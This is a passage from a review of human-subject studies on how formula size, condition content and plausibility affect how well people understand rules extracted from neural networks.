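There is reasonably good evidence that people work through shorter formulas faster, but little evidence that they understand them better. Formula size affected time in the experiments of Booth and colleagues and of Lage and colleagues. But neither group found a significant effect of size on accuracy, nor did Siu and colleagues, and removing detail did not raise accuracy in the plant experiment. All these formulas were short, with at most ten lines in the alien experiments, so the results are not evidence that anyone could use the 240 rules that REM-D extracted in one run.

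In the study by Booth and colleagues, the subject of the conditions was the only property that affected all three of accuracy, time and confidence. Most participants found the hand game hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic needed to tell whether a condition held. A computer treats "my left hand plus your right hand makes five" as one condition, just like "a car is in front of me". A size penalty on extracted formulas has the same flaw, since it adds as much for a weighted sum of 57 email features as for "age > 50".

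Readers also judge whether a rule is plausible. Before their main study, Chen and colleagues watched 14 people build rules with a more accurate guideline at hand. Most preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning, and one said that aiming for accuracy led to illogical choices. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim argue in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) that two models can separate classes equally well but differ in plausibility, so simplicity should not be the only measure of interpretability. However, aiming for plausible explanations is risky, because a faithful rule should look absurd if the network has learned something absurd, and a method that favours plausible rules could hide the fault.

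One way to improve the penalty is to test candidate models on people. The algorithm in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* does this during the search and is designed to keep the number of tests small. Its results suggest that different simple measures of interpretability suit different data sets. If so, no single λ or way of counting conditions would work for all of them.

The conditions in the rules these experiments tested all used words that participants could understand, even when the subject was an alien's diet. None of the studies tested a rule such as "neuron 1007 is on". The findings on new concepts suggest that such rules would be slow to use even with a dictionary of what each neuron represents, and people would misunderstand the rules if the dictionary were wrong.
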